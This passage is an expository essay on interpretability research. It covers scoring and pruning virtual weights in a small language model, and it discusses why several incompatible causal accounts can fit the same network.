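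Of the 4,096 direct weights from "IN" to the logits, the largest is the one to "utions" mentioned earlier. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, any change this weight makes to the prediction is for the worse. This example doesn't depend on anyone's choice of features, since both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w into a logit,

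effectiveness = ½ w² · average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. The average is over a large sample of text. The formula resembles Optimal Brain Damage's estimate, ½hw², with the average in place of the curvature.

A large weight hardly matters if everything else in the model makes its target very unlikely. Suppose a token makes up 1% of the text and has two weights. One is 2, and its target has a probability of 0.0001 when the token appears. The other is 0.5, and its target has a probability of 0.2. Their effectiveness is 0.000002 and 0.0002, so the smaller weight is 100 times as effective.

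A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. It is negative if the weight does harm. For a weight into a logit, the change in loss at each token is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

where the last term applies only if the target is the correct next token. Take a weight of 1 whose source has an activation of 1 and whose target has a probability of 0.5. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 if the target is correct and lowers it by 0.38 if it isn't. If the target is correct half the time, the weight's helpfulness is 0.12.

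Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues used up to a billion tokens to find out which effect was larger. For "utions" after "IN", the last term never applies. The remaining term is always negative when the weight is positive, so the weight must be harmful. This conclusion requires knowing only that the weight is positive and that "utions" never follows "IN".

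The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible upper-case continuations.

### Where size misleads and where it doesn't

Helpful and harmful weights occur across the whole range of sizes. Among the weights from "IN" to the logits, the median size is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is only about 1/10,000 of the highest. Size is therefore a poor predictor of which of these weights matter.

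Large weights are misleading for some features but not for others. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the Chinese full stop and fragments of Chinese characters. These weights are very helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness hardly changes the order. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights raise tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these down the list, though some harmful weights remain near the top.

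A large weight can also mislead because another path cancels its effect. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but each position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Together they never supply more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active, so the feature depends less on a token's position than the direct weights suggest.

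Negative weights from whitespace tokens other than line breaks, such as runs of spaces, explain this feature's behaviour. Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar input through attention, and the negative weights cancel that input on the other whitespace, which stops the feature from responding there. Turner and colleagues found this cancellation by recording both inputs in ordinary runs, without an ablation.

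They measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights of all six kinds. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. Some moderately effective weights were helpful and others were harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

This pattern makes sense for a model trained to reduce its loss, because training is more likely to change a harmful weight if its effect is large. The pattern also means that effectiveness, which is calculated without the correct answers, is good evidence of usefulness only at the top of its range.

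### How many weights remain

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Before pruning, the model's loss was 3.38 nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.01 means that the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1% lower on average. Removing weights by size did much more damage at every level. But when only 1% of the weights were left, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

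Even after 85% of the weights are removed as interference, a one-layer model still has about 50 million, so it is not as small and readable as hoped. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. This is weak evidence that many weights are helpful, since a weight with no real effect would have a positive average about half the time by chance. But tens of percent of the weights were still helpful when Turner and colleagues counted only those statistically distinguishable from zero. They therefore doubt that a better way of scoring individual weights would produce a much sparser model.

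A researcher could keep fewer weights by also discarding those that help only slightly. In the sample, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. But 2.43% of the full set is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as in the original model. These figures are also based on the assumption that the effects of removing many weights simply add up, which they may not.

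### Toy networks with a known answer

Nobody knows which connections a language model would have if it had enough dimensions. In a toy network, researchers can decide this in advance. Olah and colleagues trained networks to imitate the calculation

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a known 128 × 128 matrix that is mostly zeros. The signals had to pass through only 16 dimensions. The resulting interference weights overlapped in size with the real ones, so no cutoff on size could separate them.

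If A is known, interference can be defined as the difference between the virtual weights and the ideal ones. It can also be defined by the change in loss when each weight is removed. Olah and colleagues mostly used the second definition, and Turner and colleagues adopted it for the language model, where the ideal weights are unknown.

Olah and colleagues also found evidence of interference without ablation. They trained a simpler network twice, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The real connections were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to the corresponding weights in the other. A researcher could therefore retrain a model and trust only the connections that recur. This would take a lot of compute for a large model, and it fails when both networks learn the same arrangement of features, as some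 toy networks do. Olah and colleagues present all their results as preliminary.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128-feature experiment but kept the weights leading into the 16 dimensions fixed. They object that removing weights one at a time ignores how the weights interact. Their method learns a score for every weight so that, for any number of weights kept, keeping the highest-scoring ones gives the lowest loss.

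This ranking worked better than ranking by size or by the simpler measures that Olah and colleagues had tried. Removing some of the lowest-scoring weights lowered the loss below that of the full network, which confirms that those weights were harmful as a group. But the method relies on ablation even more than removing single weights does, since it runs the network with many different sets of weights missing.

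### Weighting a connection by how often it is used

Measuring the effect of every virtual weight is impractical in a large model, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined virtual weights between features in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Turner and colleagues, many connected features there were never active together in millions of tokens. The researchers therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how often its two ends were active together. The simplest version, expected residual attribution (ERA), is

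ERA = virtual weight × average of (source activation if the target is active, otherwise 0)

A variant called TWERA also counts cases more heavily when the target is strongly active. Both need only the network's weights and ordinary activations. In the tiny language model, Turner and colleagues found that a version of ERA gave results similar to those from effectiveness.

ERA can miss the effect of connections that keep their target off. In the two-neuron network (A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(x − 2A), y = A + B), the weight from A to B is −2, but A and B are never active together, so its ERA is 0, the same as for an unused connection. Yet removing this weight would double y for every positive x. When two components are never active together, their connection may therefore be irrelevant, or it may be what keeps the target off.

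Turner and colleagues deal with this by calculating what the target would have been without the weight, using the weights and activations from an ordinary run. At x = 1, the sum going into B is −1 with the weight and 1 without it, so B would rise from 0 to 1.

Measures of this kind also depend on the choice of text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA values often differ greatly from the underlying weights and so may reflect the dataset more than the model. Their own method, WeightLens, has an outlier rule that would probably have excluded "utions" in the case of "IN", because the weights from "IN" are roughly normally distributed and few, if any, would pass a threshold of four standard deviations. But the rule would have excluded the smaller weights to "E" and "T" too. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also say that they cannot check the tokens a feature promotes in the way they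 check the tokens that activate it.

Their objection is fair if the aim is to describe the network apart from any particular text. But a description of what the connections normally do has to depend on the text, because the same weights can be more or less useful on different inputs, as they are in the network with five sources. A better way to handle this dependence is to state the input distribution and test whether the results hold on other distributions.

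### Whether the standard has to be ablation

Adding the input distribution reduces the need to perform ablations, but it still leaves a need for counterfactuals, because helpfulness is defined as the effect of an ablation. For weights into the logits, which make up over a third of the total, the formula above gives the exact result of an ablation from an ordinary run. Measuring helpfulness for the other weights took much more computation, so Turner and colleagues did it only for samples. This supports the modest reading of "without intervention".

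Removing a virtual weight is also an unusual intervention, because virtual weights are products of the model's matrices and no edit to the original parameters removes just one of them. As elsewhere, removing weights one at a time misses the effect of backups. In the two-neuron network, the weight from x to A would count as irrelevant, although it carries the whole signal in the ordinary run.

Someone who thinks of causation as production could reject the standard altogether. Whenever "IN" appears, its weight to "utions" adds a definite amount to that logit. This contribution is as real as any other, and the loss only determines whether it is useful. Like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood, the weight is a by-product, so it doesn't explain why training kept the matrices that produce it.

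Whether a researcher can ignore such by-products depends on what she wants to know. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Someone studying those failures would need to account for the interference weights. Olah and colleagues think these weights probably matter much less for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue intended goals, but are not fully convinced.

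### Whether a better basis would help

A researcher who wants to rely on weights can reply that Turner and colleagues divided the model into the wrong parts. They used tokens, positions and transcoder features, but the same network can be dense in one description and sparse in another. Suppose that any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can lead to any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting each pair directly takes a million weights, while connecting them through one intermediate unit for "a word has just ended" takes 2,000. Turner and colleagues themselves think that finding a better basis is the most promising way forward.

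Changing the basis can also just hide the problem. We could describe the network with five sources in terms of the two dimensions that carry the signals. That would leave no virtual weights to misread, but each dimension would mix all five sources, so its role would be hard to state. Turner and colleagues expect the pieces found by parameter decomposition to have virtual weights between them too, with similar interference.

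It may also be wrong to assume that a network's weights are a sum of separate pieces. Olah and colleagues give the example of two features, x₁ and x₂, that both have to be doubled. If they are never active together, a network can store them in one dimension as h = x₁ − x₂, and then

ReLU(2h) = 2x₁ and ReLU(−2h) = 2x₂

A single weight of 2 does both jobs, whereas a separate weight of 2 for each job would add up to 4. One could treat the shared weight as a single unit here, but Olah and colleagues think this is less natural when features only partly share their weights.

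Turner and colleagues would count it as success to find a basis in which almost all the weights are ineffective or harmful and the few that remain can be interpreted. This would make the network easier to read, but a researcher would still need data to find out which weights to discard. Relying on weights alone would require a basis in which the largest weights are also the ones that matter. The pruning test could show this if removing the smallest weights did no more damage than removing the least effective ones. In the present basis, removing the smallest weights does far more damage, and passing the test in one model would not guarantee the same result in another.

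## Whether the evidence fixes a single causal account

Several accounts of what a network's components do might fit all of its weights and the result of every possible intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a neural network contains its own explanation, so there is one right account to find. Experiments on small networks suggest that thousands of incompatible accounts can pass the usual tests.

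Complete knowledge of the weights and a complete set of interventions leave the same causal questions open, because in a deterministic network with a known architecture a researcher can work out each from the other. A researcher can use the weights to calculate the result of any intervention, and can use the results of interventions to work out the weights. In the two-neuron network (A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(x − 2A), y = A + B), for example, setting A to 0 at x = 1 makes B equal to 1, and setting A to 0.25 makes B equal to 0.5, so the weight from A to B must be −2.

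### Different weights for the same function

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. Doubling a positive number before or after a ReLU gives the same result, so we can double the weight into A and halve the weights out of it:

A = ReLU(2x), B = ReLU(x − A), y = ½A + B

The output is still ReLU(x) for every x. Deleting B also leaves the output unchanged on every input. The table compares the three networks at x = 1.

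| | Original | A rescaled | B deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from x to A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Activation of A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight from A to y | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Direct contribution of A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removal effect of A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rescaling changes the weights and activations but none of the causal facts about A. Since the scale of the neuron is arbitrary, the size of a single weight is not very informative. Deleting B, however, changes the effect of removing A.

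Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, y = 3 ReLU(x) + 5 ReLU(−x) and y = 5 ReLU(−x) + 3 ReLU(x) are the same function, but the first neuron responds to positive inputs in the first version and negative inputs in the second. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so "neuron 1" in one trained network need not correspond to "neuron 1" in another.

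A researcher can tell these networks apart, and so know whether removing A would matter, by examining their weights but not by observing only their inputs and outputs. This kind of ambiguity is therefore a problem only for inferring a mechanism from behaviour.

### One network divided in different ways

A harder problem arises when the weights are fixed and known but researchers disagree about which units to describe. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with their pair-matching task. The algorithm described earlier compares P (whether the first pair matches) with Q (whether the second does). A second algorithm computes P, computes the final answer R directly from all four inputs, and passes R to the output.

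The second algorithm doesn't store Q. But P and R have the same value exactly when the second pair matches, so we can define Q as "P and R agree" and describe the second algorithm as if it were the first. The intervention is then more complicated. Setting P to true in the first algorithm changes one variable, but to get the same effect in the second, we also have to change R so that it checks only the second pair.

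Whether the second system carries out the first algorithm therefore depends on which interventions we allow. We can't determine which ones to allow from the weights or from the results of the interventions.

### Counting rival accounts

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the accounts that standard tests accept. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits gave perfect answers. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

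Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is on and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first is on or only the second is. The team searched for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables under every interchange intervention, and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, with several for each algorithm.

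A small example explains how one neuron can have several readings. With inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, let

H₁ = ReLU(a + b), H₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), H₃ = ReLU(a + b)

y = ½H₁ − 2H₂ + ½H₃

| Inputs that are on | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

H₂ is clearly AND. But H₁ takes three values, and a logic gate outputs only two. If we count both 1 and 2 as "on", H₁ is OR, and if we count only 2 as "on", it is AND. The same is true of H₃. The output is consistent with any reading in which at least one of H₁ and H₃ is OR, which leaves three accounts. Two of them give H₁ and H₃ different roles, although the neurons are copies of each other.

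An intervention can rule out some of these accounts. With neither input on, setting H₁ to 1 makes y equal to ½. The account in which H₁ computes OR and H₃ computes AND predicts 1, so it is wrong. The weights show that H₁ and H₃ each supply half of the output, which is why y is ½. But in the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, all 159 matches had already passed the interchange test.

Larger networks had more accounts. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of consistent readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks in which the search found none. Training one network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the numbers. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network must have at least that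 many, unless its earlier layers contain no valid circuit.

These counts show that passing the deletion test is poor evidence for any particular account. When everything outside a circuit is deleted, what remains can work by a rule that the full model doesn't use, as Drori found in weight-sparse models. The counts therefore don't mean that the network computes XOR in 45,543 ways.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

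The interchange tests in earlier sections look for an algorithm's variables in neurons or in directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any one-to-one map between a layer's activations and a new set of variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if there is no limit on the map. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it.

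Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Because each input has its own hidden state, the map can label each state with the values that the algorithm's variables should have for that input. An interchange intervention then combines labels from two inputs. If no input produces that combination, the map can assign it to any unused state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such maps can be learned, first using a version of the pair-matching task on a small trained network. Linear maps matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which looks like evidence about where the network represents the relevant variables. But flexible non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. Agreement also exceeded 80% in a network with random, untrained weights.

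The result was more extreme on the indirect object task. The algorithm records which of two orders the names appear in and uses this to choose the answer. Non-linear maps reached 100% agreement with untrained Pythia models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since it assumes that the network gives the right answers. In Pythia-410M, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, a large enough non-linear map gave nearly perfect agreement at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to this only once the model was fully trained.

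We can therefore conclude little from high agreement unless we know how flexible the map was. An untrained model has no learned method to discover, so the map must have supplied the structure. But the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the pair-matching task, no map got much above 50% for an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

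### Different circuits for the same computation

Rival circuits also occur in language models, but they may implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models handle rare and common words differently. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, as induction heads do. The researchers took three samples of tokens from each of four frequency bands and three from a control that mixed the bands. For each sample, a pruning program found one circuit in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, giving 75 circuits.

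The program removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the prediction. The order of testing can decide which connections it keeps. In the capped network from the section on backups (A = B = ReLU(x), y = min(1, A + B)), a program that tests A first at x = 1 will remove it, because B alone is enough to give y = 1, and must then keep B. If it tests B first, it will keep A instead. The two circuits have no neuron in common, although the network and its computation are the same.

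Something similar seems to have happened in the Pythia models. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared about 37% of their combined connections, compared with only about 39% for circuits from different samples of the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. Swapping activations between bands also worked almost exactly as well as swapping them within a band.

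To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

The evidence for a single mechanism is good but incomplete. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer tokens scored 92% on common ones, while circuits found with common tokens scored 72% on rarer ones. The researchers think the gap arose because the circuits for rarer tokens were larger. They didn't test for differences at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

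### What a finite experiment can certify

He and colleagues ask how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Their observer doesn't know how the system works inside, and has to infer this by choosing what to set and what to record. The answer depends on the closest alternative mechanism that would make the claim false. Let D be the average amount of information that a trial gives against this alternative when the observer chooses trials as well as possible. To be sure of establishing a true claim, the observer needs

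average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D

where α is the accepted risk of asserting a false one.

Suppose an intervention turns on a unit with probability 0.9, and α is 0.05.

| Probability under the closest alternative | Information per trial | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 0 | No number is enough |

The two mechanisms in the last row predict the same results, so more of the same data can't distinguish them. Experiments that only set inputs and read outputs can have this problem. For example, He and colleagues' recurrent network and feed-forward chain behave identically but differ in integrated information (φ). Recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

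Recording internal activity isn't always enough to settle on a single causal account either. In another network, two of the five units are hidden from the observer. Each unit is noisy, with a fidelity that runs from 0 for pure chance to 1 for perfect reliability. The recording depends on the hidden units only through the product of their fidelities, however long it runs. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore can't be distinguished from 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. This leaves about a third of the integrated information undetermined. Setting one hidden unit even once distinguishes the two cases, because the imposed value doesn't depend on that unit's fidelity.

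This is a strong argument for intervention when part of the mechanism is hidden, but someone who has a trained network's weights already has the mechanism that the observer must infer. He and colleagues argue that open weights make such tests "cheaper, not unnecessary", because there are too many prompts to try them all. That is a fair point about claims about averages over prompts, such as how often a set of heads is enough to determine the answer.

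One study tested claims of this kind on the indirect object task. For each set of attention heads, it copied the heads' outputs from a run on a different prompt and checked whether the model then preferred that prompt's answer. It defined circuit size as the smallest number of heads for which the model did so more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each. All six models had between 98.9% and 99.8% accuracy, so accuracy did not indicate the difference in circuit size.

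In each of the five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed. A precise question about a circuit can therefore have a unique answer, even if that answer doesn't identify the algorithm the heads follow. The answer still depends on the cutoff, since some of the models needed three heads when He and colleagues raised it to 95%.

He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered 223 claims that a given number of heads would be enough for a task, and predicted how many interventions each test would take. They certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range. But a single sufficient set certifies a claim, so the certificate doesn't rule out other sets of the same size.

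### Accepting several accounts or narrowing them down

One response is that several accounts can be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This justifies accepting several accounts that predict the same experimental results, but not an account that predicts the wrong result for an intervention, as one reading of H₁ and H₃ does.

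Another option is to restrict the maps between network and algorithm. Linear maps are the usual choice, and the results from untrained models show that this restriction rules out some matches. Researchers disagree about whether it is the right one. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues reply that nobody has yet found a causal variable encoded this way in a pretrained large language model, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. Even simple maps don't guarantee a single answer, since the 159 matches for XOR used maps that assigned each variable to its own set of neurons.

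Geiger and colleagues think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. If a researcher only wants to control a network on a fixed set of inputs, they see little reason to reject a complicated map that works for those inputs. If she wants to predict what the network will do on new inputs, the map has to work for those too. For example, if she concludes that a network compares two pairs of shapes by checking whether each pair matches, her account should also predict the network's answers when arrows replace the shapes. A map that works like a lookup table will probably fail this test.

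A stricter approach requires an account to fit the weights, the ordinary activations and the interventions together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard partly meets this requirement, because it requires an explanation to match the network's activations at every layer as well as its output. Even this needs a limit on what counts as a match, since almost any algorithm can be made to match the network if the map between them is unrestricted.

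In the XOR example with three neurons, the combined requirement rules out all three logic-gate readings. In the remaining account, H₁ and H₃ each supply half the number of inputs that are on, and H₂ subtracts 2 when both inputs are on. Merging H₁ and H₃ into a single unit that counts the inputs gives a second account, but the two agree about every intervention that both can describe, so no experiment could show that one of them is wrong.
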